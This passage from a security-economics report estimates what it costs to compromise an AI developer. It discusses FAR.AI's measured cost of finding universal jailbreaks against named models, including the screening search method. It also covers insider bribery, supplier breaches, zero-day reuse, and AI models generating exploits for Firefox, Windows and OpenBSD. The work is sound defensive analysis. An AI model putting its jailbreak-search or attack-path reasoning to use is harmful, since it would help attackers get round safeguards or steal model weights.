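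Kaur also gives the standard correction for trials that resemble one another, which is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If two firms run seven campaigns each and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 4. The 14 campaigns are then worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the highest chance of success consistent with their results rises from 19 per cent to about 58 per cent. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a rough approximation. Nobody knows the correlation for red teams either, but it would have to be very small for 14 campaigns to be as strong evidence as the table suggests.

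### A dollar metric where attempts are cheap

Statistics of this kind work much better when an attempt costs cents. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published such a measure in July 2026, an estimate of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. The figures measure the safeguards on a model's answers, not the security of the company.

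In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four models. Their simplest figure is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies they spent about $3,650 in total.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and wants to be sure that it is reliable. So Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who works through the candidates one by one. The attacker tries each on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors go on to a full test of 103 requests, enough to tell a reliable jailbreak from a lucky one. The estimated cost is roughly

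price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds.

In an invented example, each attempt costs five cents, one candidate in ten survives the first screening, and one in 50 passes the full test. Every candidate gets 8 attempts in the screening and survivors get 95 more, so the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. One success takes 50 candidates on average, which cost 50 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $44. If the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, the model has fewer separate weaknesses to find, and a final factor raises the cost. If that factor is 2, the cost is about $88.

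| Model | Universal jailbreaks found in random search | Average spent per jailbreak | Estimated cost for an attacker who screens | Estimated cost without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $102–$206 in four fields, over $14,200 in biology | $719–$954 in four fields, over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $307–$581 in four fields, over $14,200 in biology | $1,900–$6,200 in four fields, over $14,200 in biology |
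| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five fields | Over $14,200 in all five fields |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five fields | Over $14,200 in all five fields |

Where no jailbreak worked, the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use the same reasoning as for failed campaigns. If 1,000 candidates all fail, the share that works could still be as high as about three in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

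That wording is too strong, because 333 is only an average. If three candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker has about a 26 per cent chance of finding one among the first 100. The bound is also the same for every pairing of model and field in which nothing worked, including biology on Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to break in the other four fields. It therefore reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched, and can't be used to judge which of the unbroken models is stronger.

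The bound also applies only to someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 became universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far higher rate than with random search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The price per attempt is a marginal cost, since it covers only the use of the model and not the work of building the toolkit.

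FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety" and explains that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for it. Timm and colleagues also show that their middle estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranges from $285 to $3,300 depending on how many requests the attacker uses for screening, although the order of the models stays the same. A cost figure for a company should likewise show how much it depends on the testers' choices. A comparison between two companies that faced the same test might well be more reliable than either figure alone.

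### Making each campaign count

FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts. Nobody can run even a hundred serious campaigns against a company, so each one has to provide more evidence. Kaur shows what this depends on. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds if the company is weak, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the company is strong. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the company is weak by

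(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

A good campaign therefore nearly always succeeds against weak companies and rarely against strong ones. If a team beats 90 per cent of weak companies but also 85 per cent of strong ones, its failure to beat a company is only weak evidence that the company is strong.

Kaur's rule sets how much evidence is needed by comparing the harm from trusting something unsafe with the harm from a needless delay. If the first harm is a hundred times greater, and the odds that the thing is unsafe are even at the start, the red team's failures have to cut those odds by a factor of a hundred. The next table uses illustrative success rates and assumes that the campaigns are independent.

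| Success rate against a weak company | Success rate against a strong company | Probability of weakness after one failure, starting from 50% | Failures needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 3 |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 8 |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 12 |
| 20% | 5% | 46% | 27 |

Three excellent campaigns provide stronger evidence here than 20 timid ones. This is consistent with the finding that three failures leave open a 63 per cent chance of success, because that figure was calculated without any assumptions about the teams. The extra confidence comes entirely from knowing the two success rates, and no one has published them for red teams hired by AI developers.

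Kaur's remedy is a positive control, a target with a known weakness on which testers can measure their success rate. AI laboratories often build such reference models, but almost none report the rate. A developer could do something similar by copying part of its network, planting weaknesses in the copy and counting how many the red team finds. The measured rate would be too high if the planted weaknesses were easier to find than real ones. But if the team missed most of them, its failure to compromise the real system would be very weak evidence that the system is secure.

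### Giving testers what a state would have to win

If a red team spends three months failing to get past the outer defences, the developer learns nothing about the inner ones. *AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 agenda by researchers from the testing company Irregular, RAND and other organisations, proposes starting some exercises inside the outer defences. Its experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among all their priorities. Commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 operation.

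The agenda therefore recommends giving the testers what such a state could obtain. They might receive an insider's credentials, the network access that a zero-day would provide, entry to buildings, and detailed knowledge of the systems. A specification should also set the person-years of elite expertise and the operating budget, because vague guidance lets a company underfund an exercise and still claim compliance. It should permit aggressive methods, including deceiving staff, and define when the team may work without the security staff's knowledge. It should also cover what happens to weaknesses that the testers notice but fail to exploit. For a cost estimate, these are unfinished attack paths that someone with more time might complete.

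The cost of an attack must include the price of any access the developer gave the testers for free. In the invented exercise, the testers spent $800,000 and were given a position inside the network and an employee's account. The position inside the network might have required an exploit for a network device, for which the broker Crowdfense offers up to $100,000. The employee's account is harder to price. If an attacker could get one for between $50,000 and $500,000, the whole attack would cost between $950,000 and $1.4 million. RAND puts a crime syndicate's budget at $1 million, so whether the exercise shows that a syndicate could afford the attack depends on the price of the employee's account.

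Because the team succeeded, its result supports an upper bound, and the cautious figure is the higher one. If the team had failed, the cautious figure would be the lower one, and the exercise would represent an outsider's attack costing $950,000, even though the testers spent only $800,000. Granting access can make a failure more informative, because a team that can't reach the weights from inside the network would hardly have done better if it had first had to break in. But the failure would be evidence only about paths through that account and position, and a supplier or a different employee might offer an easier one.

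The chance of getting the access matters as well as its price. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting the account and an 80 per cent chance of getting into the network, and that a team with both succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so $1.4 million doesn't buy the 80 per cent chance of success that a cost figure might imply. Breaking in could also alert the defenders, a risk the testers didn't face. But a state that already has a suitable exploit and a recruit inside the company would pay little extra for the network access or the account.

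The more access the developer grants, the more the cost estimate depends on these guesses. In the extreme case, the developer could give the testers permission to copy the weights. They would succeed at once and spend almost nothing, so the estimate would consist almost entirely of a guess at what that permission would cost a real attacker. An OC5 exercise comes closest to this extreme, because an attacker with $1 billion and several years to prepare could gain a great deal of access. Such an exercise is much better at showing a developer what would happen after a state got in than at estimating what getting in would cost.

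The testers' incentives also affect how much we can learn from a failed attempt to break in. Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside evaluators of AI models were getting days instead of weeks to do their work. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A red team that depends on a developer for its next contract is in much the same position. *AI Security Priorities* recommends paying red teams in ways that reward thorough discovery, approving the teams in advance, setting deadlines for repairs, and retesting afterwards.

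Irregular would profit from many of these recommendations. It sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments, two of the agenda's authors co-founded it and hold equity, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The agenda discloses all of this, and RAND had reviewers with no financial interest check whether Irregular's interest had influenced the recommendations. The claim that no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker is easier to believe coming from Irregular because it describes a limit of the company's own product. The high ranking for new red-teaming specifications deserves more suspicion. But the agenda also recommends red-teaming led by governments, which can use secret intelligence about real attackers and may do it better than a commercial firm.

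## What market prices leave out

Exploit prices can overstate the cost of an attack, because an attacker may find a way in that needs no exploit or may already own the exploits it needs. A developer that relies on a broker's price list will then overestimate its own security.

### The price of an insider

In May 2025 someone emailed Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, claiming to have customer records and internal documents. Coinbase (2025) told the US securities regulator that the sender had apparently obtained the material by paying several contractors or employees. The sender demanded a ransom, which Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) puts at $20 million, and Coinbase refused to pay it.

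The most detailed figures for the bribes come from a lawsuit against TaskUs, an outsourcing firm whose staff in India handled customer support for Coinbase. According to the complaint, the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). One agent sometimes took 200 photographs in a day, which would have earned her $40,000, and her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers.

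CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* gives the alleged total as $500,000. At $200 each, that would cover only 2,500 photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Perhaps some photographs showed several customers, or the hackers paid for only some of the photographs. TaskUs says the allegations have no merit and that it found only two employees who stole data, although it dismissed 226 people at the site in January 2025.

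If the $500,000 figure is right, the hackers paid about $7 for each of the 69,000 or so customers whose data they obtained. Coinbase paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs, more than 600 times the hackers' $500,000, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

An AI developer can't use $200 a photograph to estimate what its own researchers would want. Fortune (2025) linked the agents' openness to bribes to their low wages, and a researcher with access to model weights earns far more and has more to lose. The bribes also bought only what a support agent could see. Coinbase says the thieves got no passwords or private keys that control customers' money. A developer's support contractors might be just as cheap to bribe, but they shouldn't be able to reach the weights.

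The deterrence formula gives a rough idea of what bribe a better-placed employee would want. Suppose an employee sees a 20 per cent chance of being caught and would count the loss of career, reputation and freedom as a $5 million loss. A purely self-interested employee would want more than $1 million. If the developer doubled the chance of catching a thief, the price would double. But the formula doesn't cover people who betray employers out of anger, conviction or fear of blackmail. It also leaves out the briber's risk that the first person approached will report the offer.

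Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold exploit components to a Russian broker, had a job more like those at an AI developer. His contracts promised him more than $4 million, which suggests that a senior insider at a frontier developer might charge millions rather than thousands. But one case can't establish a going rate. We know what Williams charged only because investigators caught him, and insiders who were never caught may have charged much less.

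### An insider nobody had to recruit

Some insiders act for their own benefit. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, wanted to start an AI company in China. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

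A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

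Ding's copying went on for about a year at a company that most people regard as a leader in the field, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. It cannot have cost him much beyond his time. For an employee who already has access, the cost of compromising some of a developer's technical secrets may therefore be close to zero.

The case doesn't show what those secrets were worth. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). The case also concerned documents, which are much smaller and easier to remove than a frontier model's weights.

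Ding's case does provide evidence about punishment. Each trade secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). An employee considering similar theft might fear losing their career and being sanctioned more than the prison term.

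### Stolen credentials, suppliers and open doors

Outsiders can also get in without buying an exploit. In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole source code from the chipmaker Nvidia, along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) says that the group got its first access entirely by deceiving people and needed no zero-days. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, says it would be only a slight exaggeration to call them "a group of teenagers". The group's spending is unknown, but nothing in this account required a large budget.

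Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts. Secrets here are digital keys that let a person or program into a system. The second breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The intruders moved from the provider to those machines and took internal data, billing records and datasets, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

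Investors had valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July, so a high valuation is not evidence that a company is expensive to compromise. The "incomplete models" are the closest either breach came to a frontier developer's weights, though the phrase could mean partly trained models or only fragments of finished ones. Fireworks is not a frontier developer and may guard its customers' files less closely than OpenAI or Anthropic guards its best model. The public accounts also omit what the intruders spent and how they obtained the credentials. Whoever broke into the cloud provider may have used an exploit, so the second breach may have involved one at a supplier.

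Attacking a supplier can cost little per victim because one break-in may open many companies. The intruders who got into the cloud provider reached Fireworks, which held data belonging to Notion, Cursor and others. If breaking into a supplier costs $1 million and exposes 20 customers worth stealing from, the cost is $50,000 per customer. States also attack suppliers. Ladish recounts how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure companies among its many contractors. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone.

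Stolen access to AI models has a market of its own. Greig describes research by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant on groups that break into companies' AI accounts and pass the access to other groups, which resell it. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some as much as $1 million before they cut the thieves off. The stolen access presumably sells for less than these bills, since buyers could otherwise open their own accounts. Buyers can use a model but don't get its weights. The best published prices for access to a chosen target are still those of the Chinese contractor i-Soon.

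Other ways of breaking in are not for sale, so they have no market price. RAND's list of attacks includes exploiting misconfigured systems and finding extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places. An attacker who finds one pays only for the search. If a researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, stealing them costs only as much as finding that server, however much the developer has spent on protecting the original.

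The price of a tool can matter little when an attack requires physical access. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Nearly all of the attack's cost is in getting someone to plug the cable in, and that cost depends on guards, locks and the honesty of the people inside.

### Capabilities a state already owns

Analysts often judge an attack's feasibility by its cost, for example by estimating that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND objects that capable attackers, especially states, don't pay that price for each attack. They routinely build and maintain such tools and use them many times, so the marginal cost of an attack is much lower than the total cost.

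Suppose a state spends $5 million on a capability, and each attack that uses it costs another $150,000. The first attack costs $5.15 million in total. If the state uses the capability on 50 targets, each target's share of the $5 million is $100,000, so an attack costs $250,000 on average. The marginal cost of attacking one more target is $150,000, because the state has already spent the $5 million.

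A developer that looked only at the total cost would overestimate the average cost by a factor of about 20 and the marginal cost by a factor of 34, and could misjudge which attackers it can stop. For example, an OC4 operation with a $10 million budget can afford an attack with a total cost of $50 million if $45 million of that went on tools the state already has.

The state can also develop exploits with its own researchers for less than the market price. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit. At $250 an hour for eight hours a day, that is $44,000 of labour. The figure excludes the search for the flaw and searches that found nothing, so the true cost is higher, perhaps much higher. But a government that employs its own researchers pays them wages, even when brokers are offering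 millions for the same work.

### How long a zero-day lasts

Reuse saves a lot of money only if the capability lasts long enough. Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and found an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the affected product reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

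Outsiders rarely found the same flaws. After a year, they had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of flaws. If that rate stayed constant, they would find about a third of the stock over 6.9 years. Ablon warned in slides for the Black Hat security conference that the rate can change significantly with the length of the period examined.

Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* reports that the exploits came from a company that sells them to governments and other customers. One company's stock may not be typical. Brown, of Exodus, another seller, instead put the average life of an exploit at closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years (Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). An exploit that sits in a catalogue probably also lasts longer than one that customers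 use every week against well-defended targets. Both estimates are from before AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers.

The next table takes the same $5 million capability and $150,000 operating cost, and supposes that the state attacks ten targets a year.

| Life of the capability | Targets | Share of the $5 million per target | Average cost per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
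| 5 years | 50 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 6.9 years | 69 | $72,000 | $222,000 |

Even with a life of one year, the average is about an eighth of the total cost of a single attack, so RAND's objection holds despite the disagreement about how long zero-days last. However, the table assumes that the capability costs nothing to maintain. In a separate report, RAND estimated that a programme called JCW would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. For five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. At ten targets a year, each target's share would be $500,000 to $1.5 million, which is at least as much as the highest share in the table.

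Maintaining exploits is expensive partly because software keeps changing. The same report found that minor updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, and any update may break an exploit. Maintenance raises the average cost of an attack but barely affects the marginal cost, because the state pays for maintenance whether or not it attacks one more company.

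### What a government can get without buying it

Governments can also use the law to obtain flaws without paying for them. China's rule that companies report flaws within 48 hours gives the state an early look at other people's discoveries. The state may have to use these flaws quickly, because someone outside the government already knows about them and the maker may soon release a fix.

Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials decide whether the government should keep a flaw secret or tell the product's maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if flaws last long enough and others rarely rediscover them, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one. Ablon and Bogart's results would then favour keeping a large stock of flaws, which makes cheap reuse more likely.

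A government can also order people and companies within its reach to cooperate. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, but warns that developers will find their weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. The same concern applies to a developer's suppliers and data centres in those countries. An official who can demand access doesn't need to bribe anyone, and the expense of sending the demand doesn't depend on how good the developer's security is.

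Earlier thefts can make recruitment cheaper too. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records connected with US security clearances. The clearance form asks about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, so the records could help a spy decide whom to bribe or blackmail. The records cover people who sought clearances, not AI researchers in general, but a state that has collected similar data about a developer's staff would already have some of the information it needs to recruit an insider.

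### Limits that money does not lift

States don't seem to attack everyone, even if attacks are cheap for them. Part of the explanation is that we wouldn't necessarily know if they did. Ladish notes that most of the targets named in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of attacks. But states also face limits that a larger budget wouldn't remove, at least not quickly.

Market prices leave out, among other things, the limited supply of skilled people. RAND cites leaked documents showing that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, far fewer than the number of organisations worth spying on. An FBI director has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, which would be enough for 175 OC5 operations at once if each needed 1,000 people. That calculation is misleading because an OC5 operation needs people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The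 director also had a reason to emphasise the threat, having made the remark to the congressional committee that decides the FBI's budget.

For some states, money does matter. RAND also cites an estimate that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations. If that is an annual figure, a single $1 billion OC5 operation would use up more than a year's spending and force North Korea to give up nearly everything else. It could, however, pay for dozens of OC4 operations.

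An OC4 operation lasts about a year, but the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A state that sets out to steal a particular model may find that anyone can download an equally good one by the time it gets in. It would do better to aim for lasting access and take whatever the developer is training when it arrives. RAND says that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undetected for years. An intruder who stays inside can copy later models at very little extra cost, so finding intruders quickly protects future models as well as the current one.

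The third limit is the fear of exposure. An attacker who loses a zero-day by using it may have to spend millions of dollars to replace it. Ladish thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose their targets carefully for this reason.

### Putting reuse into the figure

A developer could respond to RAND by publishing the total cost and the marginal cost separately. In the example, it would report that an attack costs $5.15 million for someone starting from nothing and $150,000 for someone who already has the capability. Readers could then use the figure that fits the attacker they have in mind. But outsiders don't know which capabilities a state has, so the developer has to say what it assumes.

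Assumptions about which exploits a state already has are less arbitrary if the estimate prices each step of an attack path and separates common products from the developer's own systems. A state may well have exploits for a widely used firewall or for Linux, but it is much less likely to have one for software that only a single AI developer uses. Suppose the steps through common products cost $700,000 at broker prices, and the steps through the developer's own systems cost $2 million in labour. A state with the right exploits saves the $700,000 but still has to pay the $2 million the first time it attacks. RAND's objection is therefore strongest for developers whose defences consist mostly of widely used products.

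Another reply is to count the value of what the attacker puts at risk. If the chance that an attack exposes the capability is *d*, and replacing the capability would cost *V*, one more attack really costs

operating cost + *d* × *V*.

With a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100,000 and the attack costs $250,000. This matches the average over 50 targets, because a capability with a 2 per cent chance of exposure at each use lasts for 50 uses on average. But the cost varies widely between targets. If a frontier developer's security team has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the exploit, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the attack costs $1.65 million. At 60 per cent, it costs $3.15 million. The developer can therefore raise the cost by watching its network more closely, even if the attacker has already paid for everything the attack requires.

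*V* is hard to estimate. It may be more than $5 million if the state is using the same exploit elsewhere, because a defender who discovers it can warn the other victims, but it may be close to zero if the state expects an update to break the exploit next month. A developer should therefore expect some attacks that use exploits likely to stop working soon, because the state loses little if they are discovered.

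The simplest way to avoid the problem of hidden stocks is to use the measure only for attackers who buy what they need, but this leaves out the states that developers have most reason to fear. A lesser problem is that even criminals reuse what they have. A gang can rob many companies through one supplier, resell the same stolen credentials, or copy leaked government tools such as DarkSword.

### Which attackers the measure fits

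RAND's objection weakens lower bounds on the cost of an attack far more than upper bounds. RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the capacities of the classes below it. If a red team that had to pay for everything stole a decoy for $1 million, a state could do the same for no more than that, and probably for less. A successful test therefore gives an upper bound for every class of attacker at least as capable as the testers. But a developer's claim that an attack would cost *at least* $10 million fails if the attacker already owns most of what it needs.

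For OC1 and OC2 operations, with budgets of $1,000 and $10,000, the measure works, but exploit prices are almost irrelevant because these attackers can't afford the zero-days on a broker's list. They depend on free tools, weak passwords and other people's mistakes, and their main input is time. A developer can test itself against them cheaply and often.

The measure fits crime syndicates in OC3 best. They want a profit, have up to $1 million, and buy much of what they use. A useful figure for them has to include bribes, stolen credentials and suppliers as well as exploits. A figure would also be most useful at this level now. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, gave a similar estimate in May 2025, though she thought a few might have begun work on SL4. If companies are still near the boundary between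 SL2 and SL3, it is unclear whether a syndicate could afford to rob them, and a test could help answer that question.

Insiders belong to the same class, but the measure fits them badly because an employee like Ding may spend nothing. A developer can judge that risk better by counting the people who can copy the weights without help and estimating how likely it would be to catch someone who tried.

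For OC4 operations, a developer can still use the marginal cost if it specifies which tools it assumes the attacking state has and includes the expected loss from exposing them. This will give a wide range, and the lower end matters most. An OC5 operation may have years of preparation, legal powers and access that no one can buy, so a lower bound in dollars would mean very little. Its scarce resources are its best people and its secrecy, and a government can decide that a frontier model is worth committing those people and risking exposure.

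## How AI is changing the cost of an attack

An estimate of the cost to compromise a developer needs a date, because it applies only to the defences and attack tools available at the time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser. The attacks worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took a file from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. The $1,000 figure went out of date on 27 October, when Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed a flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on.

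AI lowers the cost of an attack by helping attackers find and exploit flaws, but it also raises the cost because defenders can use the same tools to find and remove them.

### One successful run and all the others

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at building exploits that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that running the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The model found several dozen flaws, the most serious of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

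The run that found that flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. An attacker who wanted the most serious flaw would have had to budget for the whole search, which cost up to 400 times as much. For an attacker who could use any of the flaws, Pesoli and colleagues calculate an upper limit of $417 to $833 per flaw, taking "several dozen" flaws to mean 24 to 48.

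The gap between the cost of a successful run and the cost of all the runs is smaller when success is more likely. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) spent about $50 on the run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved a hard exploit-building task. He puts the true cost nearer $150 because he was running four agents at once. His target was QuickJS, a JavaScript engine at least ten times smaller and simpler than those in Chrome and Firefox.

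By Ablon and Bogart's figures, building an exploit used to take about $44,000 of labour. Carlini and colleagues describe two Linux exploits that Mythos Preview built from publicly known flaws, one for under $1,000 and the other for under $2,000, each in less than a day. They chose these two from a larger set, in which the model attempted 40 flaws and exploited more than half. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, including them would less than double the cost per exploit. Even $4,000 would be less than a tenth of the old labour cost, though the flaws in the two studies may not have been equally hard to exploit.

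*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had recently fixed. Attackers can still use such flaws because many computers run without the latest fixes for days or weeks. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

### The same price for a better exploit

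Earlier in the year, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and got two working exploits. Those also cost about $2,000 each, but they were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. The Windows exploits had to get past protections built into the operating system.

A fairer comparison uses the same task. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits, compared with two from the older model. If both models made about the same number of attempts at the same price per attempt, the cost per exploit fell by a factor of about 90. If each attempt with Mythos Preview cost five times as much, the cost per exploit still fell by a factor of about 18.

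Other models have since caught up with Mythos Preview. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the bounty platform Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview could use 21 of the flaws to run its own code, while no other model on the same set-up could do so with any of them. By August, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol led on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, and its GLM-5.3 came third (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

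### The people around the model

These prices cover the use of a model but leave out wages. Anthropic's researchers were experienced at exploiting software and had already written the program that directs the model's search. The company also hired security contractors to check each serious finding before reporting it.

Pesoli and colleagues estimate what such checking costs. When Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, it sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 counted as vulnerabilities. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours per report, checking them all costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The labour could therefore easily cost as much as the computing. (Carlini and colleagues state that all 112 reports were correct. Both accounts can be right if most of the reports described real bugs that didn't threaten security.)

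An attacker can skip much of this work because it needs to check only the flaws it plans to use. It may also need little expertise. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

The cost of preparation is harder to avoid. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on computing for the Firefox project, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, compared with a marginal cost of $1,000. They spent about as much again on Chrome without managing to compromise it.

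| Model and task | Computing bill | Result | Cost per success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: exploit QuickJS | About $150 | 1 exploit | $150 | Heelan |
| Claude Opus 4.6: exploit Firefox with some protections removed | About $4,000 | 2 crude exploits | $2,000 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview: find flaws in OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen flaws | Under $417–$833 | Carlini and colleagues |
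| Claude Mythos Preview: exploit 21 fixed Windows flaws | $15,700 | 8 exploits | About $2,000 | Xiao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3: attack current versions of Firefox | Over $100,000 | 6 versions compromised | $1,000 marginal, about $17,000 with preparation | Ament and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3: attack Chrome | About $100,000 | No success | None | Ament and colleagues |

Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. None of the tests in the table covered those steps, so the prices are for only part of an attack. In every test, the model also had a copy of the program to study, so the results apply mainly to the steps of an attack path that go through common products, rather than through a developer's in-house software.

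### A price index for attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed pricing the same set of attacks repeatedly, as economists price the same basket of goods each year to measure inflation. They think the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Test scores don't show whether this is happening, because a model can do well on a hacking puzzle without saving a real attacker any money.

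Their method begins with a basket of typical attacks, which they chose using Google's records of real incidents and of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks. The basket has seven types, including phishing, ransomware and other malicious software, and attacks that overload a website. For each type, analysts identify the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They then test how much a model reduces these demands, and combine the results into a "cost differential score". The basket would change as attackers' habits change.

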